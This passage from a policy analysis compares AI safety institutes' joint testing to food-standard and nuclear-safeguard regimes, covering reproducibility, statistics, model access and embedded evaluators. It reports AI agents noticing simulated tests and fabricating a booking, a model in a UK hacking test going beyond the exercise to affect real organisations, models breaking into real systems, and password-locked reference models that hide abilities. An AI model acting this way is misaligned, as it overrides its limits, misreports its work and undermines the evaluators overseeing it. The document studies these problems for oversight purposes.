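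Days after JMPR's meeting, the Guardian reported that the meeting's chair and co-chair both held positions at the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research organisation funded by food and chemical companies. ILSI had received large donations in 2012 from Monsanto, which sold the weedkiller glyphosate, and from a pesticide industry association. At the time of the report, the EU was about to vote on renewing its approval of glyphosate. The chair replied that his ILSI role was unpaid and that public-sector scientists like him were there to oversee its research.

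There is no good evidence that these ties changed the conclusion, and regulators in several countries reached similar conclusions. But those regulators relied on many of the same company studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. JMPR could have avoided much of the trouble by choosing another chair. Confidential data made the problem worse, because readers had to trust the people who had seen it. In 2019 an EU court ordered the EU's food safety agency to release glyphosate studies it had withheld, and the EU has since made public most studies that companies submit to the agency.

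Companies have other ways to influence Codex. Industry associations attend as observers, and governments bring outside advisers, of whom the American delegation had seven in 2023. *Global Trade* (2025), by IBFAN, a network that campaigns against the marketing of baby foods, argues that food companies and exporting countries have pushed through standards that don't protect health, and that trade rules then turn those standards into a "regulatory ceiling". IBFAN wants stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Its complaint about the ceiling is overstated, since the SPS Agreement allows countries to set stricter limits, but a poor country may well keep to the Codex standard to avoid a dispute that the EU could afford.

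### Who pays for taking part

The Codex Trust Fund has helped poorer countries since 2004. From 2016, its second phase started 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*. These projects helped governments prepare their positions, propose work and submit data. Submitting data matters because diets differ between countries, and JECFA can't take account of a diet it has no data on.

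The fund relied entirely on donations, which dried up. FAO's *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission* reports that the Codex executive committee acknowledged the fund's phase-out in 2025 and recommended that members consider other ways to support these countries. There is no obvious replacement. According to STDF (2026), FAO told the Standards and Trade Development Facility, a partnership that helps developing countries meet trade standards, that it could not take over the fund's work.

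The scientists are short of money too. JECFA depends mostly on voluntary contributions from governments through WHO. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reports that cuts reduced JECFA's October 2025 meeting to a single subject, arsenic, and delayed a review of dioxins and a meeting on veterinary drugs. Governments can keep holding Codex meetings, but they will have fewer new assessments to discuss.

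The United States contributed to the shortage by leaving WHO. President Trump's order of January 2025 immediately stopped American funding and banned contact with the agency, including meetings and emails, according to Fortin's *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation*. But the country has remained in Codex, because membership of FAO is enough. It hosted the food hygiene committee in Nashville and planned to hold the 2026 meeting on veterinary drugs in Minneapolis. An August notice in the Federal Register (2026) still described it as a member.

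American farmers have a lot to lose if the United States leaves the FAO. In NASDA's *Coalition letter encouraging continued U.S. membership in FAO*, about 50 farm and food industry groups warned that competitors would then write standards to suit themselves. Climate science has no comparable lobby, which may help explain why the same administration left the IPCC.

### What an AI network could take from this

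The call for data would be the easiest part for AI evaluation institutes to adopt. An institute could publish a list of what it needs before giving a verdict, such as the exact version of the model, its tools and filters, and the developer's own test results, including the failures. If a developer left something out, the institute could say what was missing and decline to reach a conclusion, as JECFA did with zilpaterol in 2013. Other institutes could use the same list, so developers would not have to prepare a different file for each country.

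The Network would also benefit from a separate panel of scientists who serve as individuals, whatever other tasks it takes on. The panel could assess how dangerous a capability is and leave ministers to decide whether its benefits justify the danger. Finding independent scientists would be harder than in toxicology, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have ties to the companies that build them. The glyphosate affair suggests that it is not enough for the panel's chair to disclose such ties.

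The link to trade law is the hardest part of Codex to copy. Chemical companies send JECFA confidential data because a Codex limit helps their customers export. AI developers have no similar incentive to cooperate with the Network. Another WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, already calls for governments to base product rules on international standards, but it covers goods, and companies sell most AI as an online service. Governments could create an incentive by buying only models that an institute has tested using the Network's methods.

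Any such hook should apply to methods rather than particular models, because several generations of AI would come and go in the time it took to set the zilpaterol standard. It would also make agreement harder. The Network has agreed on its guidance fairly easily so far, surely in part because little depends on it. Once a paragraph about prompts can keep a country's models out of a foreign market, its delegates will argue over that paragraph as Codex delegates argue over beef.

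## When can one institute rely on another's test results?

If the British institute has already tested a model's hacking skills, the Kenyan institute could save a lot of money by using the result. But it would first want to know whether its own testers would have found roughly the same thing. The best recent evidence on this comes from Singapore and South Korea, whose institutes ran the same test separately and compared results.

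### One test, run twice

The two institutes tested whether three AI agents could do 12 routine jobs, such as handling refunds and booking flights, without leaking sensitive information. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) described the exercise in January, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results in June. In one scenario, an agent arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The agent's notes mention that its employer might sue the other company, and only the employer's staff should read that.

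Both institutes used the same models, the same AI judge and the same yes-or-no criteria, and ran each scenario ten times per model. But each built its own software for running the tests. This table counts the runs, out of 60, in which an agent met every criterion for correctness and safety:

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
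| Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
| Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

(Singapore's software stopped 17 runs on the Korean scenarios because they took too many steps. The institutes left these out of their percentages, but the table counts them as failures.)

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software. The counts look more encouraging, since the institutes differ by at most two runs in five of the six rows, although totals can hide differences between scenarios that cancel out. The gap is large in the sixth row, where Model B succeeded on Singapore's scenarios in 58 per cent of Singapore's runs and 35 per cent of Korea's. Singapore would have reported that Model B was far better than its nearest rival, while Korea would have reported that it was slightly better.

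Nearly all of that gap comes from differences in correctness. Model B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, but it did the job correctly in 35 of Singapore's and 21 of Korea's. One possible reason is that Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the user anything, while Singapore's software passed messages between the agent and the user automatically. A model that rarely called the tool to ask questions would have done worse in Korea.

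Other pairs of institutes are at an earlier stage. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 people, but announced no joint test (春夏冬, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, 2026).

### Why competent testers disagree

The Network had already run three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean testers led the first, in November 2024, which tested a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The second, in February 2025, covered conversations in several languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes from these exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

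The Network published its third exercise, on AI agents, on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Every member except the United States took part, though the hacking tests used American software. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-source models, labelled E and F, 40 hard tasks and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. That is reassuring, but neither model was very capable, and a stronger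 one might well succeed more often with the higher limit.

Temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its next word, did matter for Model E, which did worse at high values. Model F hardly changed, probably because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. So two institutes can both report a temperature of 1 and still be testing with different amounts of randomness. (The summary by UK AISI has the two models the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

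Results also varied between attempts under identical conditions. Model F had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 easier tasks, and Model E on 39. Scores therefore depend heavily on how testers count attempts. A model that succeeds on a fifth of its attempts at each task scores 20 per cent if testers average the attempts, but about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if they count a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds.

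Some differences between institutes' results have little to do with the model. The models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so an institute that repaired the faults might get higher scores. In the Korean and Singaporean tests, the AI playing the customer sometimes invented facts, which could mislead the agent. Differences between hosting providers can be hard to spot from scores alone, according to the Network's guidance of July 2026.

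The other half of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and it showed how much results depend on the grader. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two AI judges and people who knew the languages then graded what the agents had done. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually too lenient. For instance, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human graders.

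The humans didn't always agree either. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Institutes have to agree on this beforehand because a test can't settle it.

The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller open-weight model between 14 and 35 per cent. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but not consistently. These figures are a rough guide at best, since they come from a single run and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, so the tool failed. Some harmless tasks also counted as failures because the agent couldn't use the tools. A low score in Telugu could therefore mean that the agent was dangerous, that it couldn't use the tools,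 that the translation was poor or that the grader was too strict.

### How large a gap could be luck?

Suppose two institutes test the same model on 200 tasks each, drawn separately from a large pool. In one test it solves 62 per cent and in the other 70 per cent. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary through luck, is

*√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.047*

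or 4.7 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is only 1.7 times as large. Even if the two institutes' methods were equally good at drawing out the model's abilities, they would see a gap of 8 points or more about one time in eleven.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap between the institutes' scores runs from about −1 to 17 points, so one institute's methods could still be much better. An institute that wants to use another's scores needs evidence that the gap is small, and a small test that finds no significant difference doesn't provide it.

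The institutes would learn more by running the same 200 tasks and comparing them one by one. The results might look like this:

| | Second institute: solved | Second institute: failed |
|---|---|---|
| **First institute: solved** | 120 | 4 |
| **First institute: failed** | 20 | 56 |

The scores are still 62 and 70 per cent. But the institutes got the same outcome on 176 tasks, so the whole gap comes from the other 24. If their methods were equally good, those 24 should split roughly evenly, and luck would produce a split as uneven as 20 to 4 only about once in 650 times. The standard error falls to

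*√(24 − 16² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.024*

or 2.4 points, and the confidence interval narrows to between 3 and 13 points. With separately drawn tasks, each institute would have needed nearly 800 of them to be as precise.

Pairing helps much less when outcomes on individual tasks vary unpredictably. If the institutes had disagreed on 80 tasks, split 48 to 32, the standard error would have been 4.4 points, only slightly smaller than without pairing.

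Statistics can show that the two methods differ, but the testers have to read the transcripts of the 24 disputed tasks to find out which result is right. They may find that the first institute's agent kept running out of time, or that the second's had found a file with the answers in it.

The Network's guidance covers much of the record-keeping this requires. It advises testers to keep full logs, to record the model version, the hosting provider, the version of the test code and all the settings, and to compare AI judges' grades with human ones on a representative sample. It recommends identical grading but lets prompts vary. It gives no figure for how often an AI judge may disagree with people, or for how close two institutes' scores must be before one can replace the other. Both figures would belong in advice on interpreting results, which the Network has not yet written.

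### How the IAEA checks its laboratories

The IAEA also depends on other laboratories' measurements. Its own laboratory near Vienna can analyse only about a fifth of the cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces in nuclear plants. The rest go to a network of laboratories in member states. The IAEA says the network had 26 qualified laboratories by mid-2025, including some in China, Russia and the United States.

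The precautions start at the plant, as Wagman explains in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*. Inspectors first wipe their own clothes so that analysts can allow for any particles the inspectors brought with them. The inspectors work in pairs, and only one handles the used cloths. A sampling kit holds 6 to 10 cloths, which is useful because one method of analysis dissolves the entire cloth.

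At the IAEA's laboratory, staff relabel the cloths and screen them for radioactive material. Analysts then assign at least two laboratories to examine each sample in detail. The new labels hide the country and place each cloth came from, and the agency adds its own samples to check the laboratories' work, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. A Russian laboratory therefore doesn't know whether a cloth came from Iran or Belgium, or whether the IAEA prepared it as a test, which makes it much harder for the laboratory to favor its government's allies.

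Laboratories have to qualify first, which typically takes two to five years, as Balsley, Humphrey and Baude report in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (2024). This slows testing, because the number of cloths has doubled in a decade to about 600 a year while the network has barely grown. Each sample now takes a month longer to process than in 2019.

Qualified laboratories also take part in regular comparisons. In one, *NUSIMEP-7*, the organisers gave laboratories uranium particles and scored their measurements against certified values. The IAEA's *Laboratory proficiency testing* explains that laboratories need independent proficiency tests to get accreditation under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, so this practice is normal well beyond nuclear inspection.

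The IAEA also publishes the size of error to expect from each kind of measurement. Its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) draws on more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which a plant's operator and an inspector measured the same material. Experts from inspectorates, laboratories and plants then agreed on what a typical laboratory should achieve under normal conditions. These targets have no legal force.

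When a laboratory repeats a measurement, random errors shrink but systematic errors don't. AI testers need to separate the two as well, because running a model 100 times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for a badly chosen prompt.

### Qualifying AI institutes

The Network could qualify institutes separately for each field, such as hacking, biology, agents or particular languages, so that even an institute with few staff could be the authority in one of them. In the third exercise, the AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan institute may be better placed than the British one to grade a test in Kiswahili.

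To qualify, an institute would test reference models with known properties. Suppose the organisers train an open-weight model to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, it solves 60 per cent of them. The organisers send each institute the model without the password and ask for the highest score its testers can get. An institute that reaches 55 per cent has come close to the model's known ability, but if it reaches only 35 per cent, other governments shouldn't rely on it when it finds a model harmless.

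Some reference models should have no hidden ability, to catch testers who report one anyway. The organisers would also have to interpret the results cautiously. The published error rates would probably be too low, because a deliberately installed lock may be easier to break than a capable model's own tendency to hold back.

Estimating those rates takes many trials. An institute that judges all 20 of 20 reference models correctly could still have a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With only a few reference models a year, the Network would need several years to show that an institute is very reliable, and by then the institute's staff and methods would have changed. The Network could publish the number of trials next to each rate, so that readers don't take 5 correct results out of 5 as proof that an institute is reliable.

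The IAEA's coded labels would be harder to use for AI models than for cloth samples, because testers can often find out who developed a model by asking it, and they need to know something about the model to get the best out of it. The Network could instead hide the first institute's scores from a second institute, which would repeat a random selection of the tasks. The two institutes would then compare their scores task by task.

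Even without any of this, institutes can rely on some findings more than others. If the British institute shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, another institute can read the transcript and run the attack again. If it reports that the model can't, the others have to trust that its testers tried hard enough. Qualification would matter most for these reassuring results, which a government would use to approve a model's release.

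### No kilogram of plutonium

The main objection to all this is that AI has no property that institutes can measure as consistently as the mass of plutonium, which is the same in Vienna and Moscow. Test results for an AI model may differ between institutes, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

AI tests become less useful over time. Once every leading model gets nearly everything right, a test no longer distinguishes between them. The questions may also leak into training data, and sharing them among ten institutes makes that more likely.

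Models can also detect that they are being tested. When the flight-booking site failed to load in one of the Korean and Singaporean runs, the agent treated its setting as a "demo/test environment", made up a reservation and put the flights in the calendar. In the English part of the third exercise, testers noticed at least seven cases in which agents seemed to detect that the situation was simulated. This should happen less often in more realistic set-ups, so differences in realism are another reason why two competent institutes might disagree.

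The objection is strongest against comparing models over many years. To compare institutes, the Network only needs them to test the same thing at about the same time. They can use an open-weight model, because its files don't change and a cryptographic hash can confirm that every institute has the same copy.

To compare models over time, the institutes would have to replace tests that are no longer useful, and run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. Each changeover adds some error. If each adds an independent error of 2 points, the combined error after ten changeovers is more than 6 points (2 × √10). A reported 5-point improvement in hacking over a decade would then be too small to distinguish from the accumulated error, though a 20-point improvement in one year could be reliable.

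OpenAI has suggested a measure closer to a physical unit. On 30 November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

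Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Then

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better one that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Measuring perplexity requires no special prompts, tools or judges, so two institutes with the same model and the same passages should get almost exactly the same number.

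Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected limits on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

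Kaplan works for a company that would be subject to the limits, but the first of these arguments is hard to rebut. Practice at hacking can make a model much better at it without making the model any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. Institutes could therefore agree closely on a model's perplexity without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

Institutes could still use perplexity for a more limited purpose, to check whether they are testing the same model. If two institutes can see a model's probabilities and get clearly different perplexity figures on the same passages, they are probably not testing the same model, perhaps because one hosting company has compressed its copy. They should check this before they argue about the hacking scores.

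## How can institutes get access to models that companies and governments guard?

Institutes need access to a model before they can usefully compare results, and most of the Network's members have no right to demand it. Developers decide whether an institute sees a new model before release, in what form and for how long. In September 2026 the American government intervened, and for a few weeks the British institute lost access that developers had given it for years.

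### What each kind of access lets a tester find

Access can mean anything from a customer's account to a desk in the developer's office.

| Access | What a tester can find |
|---|---|
| The public product | What ordinary users can do with the model, and how easily they get round its protections |
| Queries before release | The same, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch |
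| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who defeated the protections |
| The model's full reasoning | Whether it suspected a test, planned to mislead, or failed because a tool broke |
| Internal records | The developer's failed tests and past incidents, and how its staff use the model |
| The weights | Whether retraining brings out abilities that the model had not shown |
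| Presence inside the company | Which records exist, whether staff follow the written policies, and what worries them |

Testers don't necessarily get these forms of access in order. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed an internal Anthropic report without testing the models it covered.

Removing a model's safeguards can greatly raise its capability score. Suppose a model could solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 95 per cent of the tasks at random. A tester using the public product would record a score of 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.6). That score is a fair measure of what a casual user would get, but it vastly understates what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says companies' own risk assessments have two stages, one for capabilities and one for safeguards, and accepts that outsiders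 can help with both. An institute needs the model without safeguards for the first stage and the finished product for the second.

The unprotected version is also more dangerous to test. In one exercise, the British institute, AISI, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the model without the usual protections against hacking and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident in August 2026 and no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. The test was informative because the public product might never have behaved this way. But before handing over a model, any developer can now reasonably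 ask how an institute will contain it.

Preparing internal records for outsiders can reveal problems that the developer has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, though the company might have found it anyway.

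Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, and Anthropic had Claude read them. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would have needed nearly nine years. Outside evaluators would also have to leave most of the reading to an AI, preferably one built by another company.

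Developers are most reluctant to hand over a model's weights. An institute can get much of the benefit of having them without a copy if the developer lets it retrain the model on the developer's own computers. The testers would choose the training examples and see how the model's answers changed.

### What the public evidence missed

Anthropic argues in its public risk reports that the danger from its models is low, and it keeps fuller versions of the reports private. METR has read some of the private versions.

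*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. Examples that appeared only in the private report persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

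A government reading only the public version could have agreed with METR that the risk was low but misunderstood why. The reason matters for policy because a more capable model may also be safe if good monitoring keeps the risk low. If the risk is low because the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, governments can rely on that finding only until the company builds a stronger one, which currently takes a few months.

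METR completed its review with quite limited access. It relied on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though the company did neither. So an institute that can't get access to a model should still ask for internal documents about it.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In its public August report, the company described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. Privately, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but it didn't show how close Anthropic's estimate was to a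 doubling or how unsure the company was whether it had reached one. After seeing the private version and other unpublished data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

However, reading documents can't replace testing. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, it found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. If METR had had only this evidence, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion partly because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research by itself in key fields.

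### Who can demand access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Giving it that power would take legislation. AISI has done well so far by relying on companies' goodwill, and according to the paper, its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

The American institute also began with voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. In 2026 companies went a little further in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge is limited, because each company can still choose which one it works with.

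The SAFE AI Act, a US congressional discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill immediately, the evaluators would probably not begin work until mid-2028.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of any member of the Network. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents don't settle whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A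 developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce.

They are poorly suited to testing before release, though. The Act governs models that companies put on the European market and largely exempts research and development before that point. It would be hard to use against a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but there is much room to argue about what that means.

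### The White House and the British institute

Before the dispute became public, Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations", which excluded AISI. It had also announced that it was working with the U.S. government to include more partners at home and abroad.

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September.

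A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), said the request came amid growing concern in the White House about models' hacking abilities.

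The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in software faster than its owners can fix them is dangerous to share, and it makes sense to fix the most important systems first. But letting a few government testers in an allied country use a model exposes American systems much less than a commercial launch does. The claim about long-standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's years of testing American models before release, unless American agencies had quietly tested them first each time.

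On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real gap was probably longer. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 before the first report. Outside testers often get only a few weeks with a model before release, so even a 17-day interruption could take up most of that time.

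AISI lost access because the developers' home government objected, and an informal request was enough. Anthropic had good reason to comply because, according to Bloomberg, the government had blocked it earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. No one has reported that AISI did anything to lose the companies' cooperation. If this can happen to Britain, a close ally with a well-funded institute, the Network's other members can hardly count on better treatment.

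An institute therefore needs consent from both the developer and the developer's government. States gave the IAEA such consent in advance, by treaty. The United States is unlikely to sign a treaty on this soon, but a short agreement between two governments could give the developer's government a fixed period, say ten days, to review a new model before the developer is free to share it. The US government could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

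### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety policies, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks.

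On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out the terms they thought such evaluators would need. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
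- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or critical intellectual property.
- Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their money.
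- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories point to AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to write such conditions down. The research organisations METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it. METR's adoption came with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies could go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so rival developers will give the same outside evaluator access. The conditions are sensible, even though staff of METR and SecureBio signed the open letter in a personal capacity and both organisations stand to get the work it calls for.

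Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is an odd choice given the letter's first condition, because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025 and helps its clients adopt Claude.

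In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. The last point is the most serious, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's reports repeatedly and kept its access, which is some evidence of independence, though it has not yet tried to stop a release.

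Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no accepted standards to check companies' claims against. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that other researchers can argue about what it means.

Events soon supported this argument. In November, METR published its first results on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings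 depended on them, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The open letter's conditions might not have prevented this, since they allow redactions to protect critical intellectual property. Publishing all the evidence isn't realistic if it would help a rival build a more capable model sooner. But a second team with the same access could read the hidden evidence separately and publish its own conclusion. If the two teams disagreed, readers would at least know that the evidence was ambiguous.

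Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets are also targets for theft. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

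### Four ways to arrange access

The simplest arrangement is for the institute in the developer's country to test each model on behalf of all the members. CAISSI would test American models and share the results with the others. The developer would deal with one institute, no foreigner would have access to the model, and the home government would have little reason to object. But the other members would have to trust that government, which may want to protect a successful company, or to conceal how good a model is at hacking because its own intelligence agencies intend to use it. The reported plan to move senior CAISSI officials to the White House would make these possible motives harder for foreign governments to overlook. The home institute would also choose tests according to its own priorities, so Kenya might wait a long time for CAISSI to test a model in Kiswahili.

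A visiting team would be easier for the other members to trust. Testers from several institutes would work at the developer's offices, under limits like those that protect trade secrets at nuclear plants. They could use a version of the model without safeguards, read records and question staff. To place six testers at each of five companies, the Network would need 30 people, who would cost $15 million a year assuming $500,000 per person, including computing and security. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Recruiting 30 qualified people whom the American government would let in could be harder than paying them.

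The files would stay on the premises, but visitors can remember what they read, and a company may worry about where those visitors will work next. A team that stays for years may also grow too friendly with its hosts. Rotating people between companies would reduce that problem, but each new company would have to trust someone who knows a competitor's secrets. The host government could also refuse visas, or ban foreigners from using the models, as it reportedly did with Anthropic's models earlier in 2026.

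The Network could instead use a remote secure facility, a computing centre where developers install their models and institutes test them from their own offices. The initial cost would be high because a frontier model needs many expensive chips, but each additional test would be fairly cheap, and small institutes would not have to send anyone abroad. The facility could keep the weights secure and hide the institutes' questions from the developer. However, it would hold several of the world's most valuable models in one place, so a break-in could be disastrous. Testers would also lack access to the developer's records and staff, and would have missed the examples that changed METR's mind about Anthropic's monitoring.

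If the facility were in the United States, the White House could have the connection cut as easily as it stopped the sharing in September 2026. Putting it in a neutral country would avoid that risk, but the American government would first have to let the weights leave the United States.

Governments could also make testing a legal condition for selling a model in their market. Most of the burden would fall on the developer and its customers, through fees and later launches, but the government would still need competent testers and lawyers. It would also need strict confidentiality rules, because a company that must hand over its secrets can no longer withhold them from an institute with poor security. The method works best for a large market such as the EU, which a developer would be reluctant to give up. A developer might choose not to launch in a small country that required testing.

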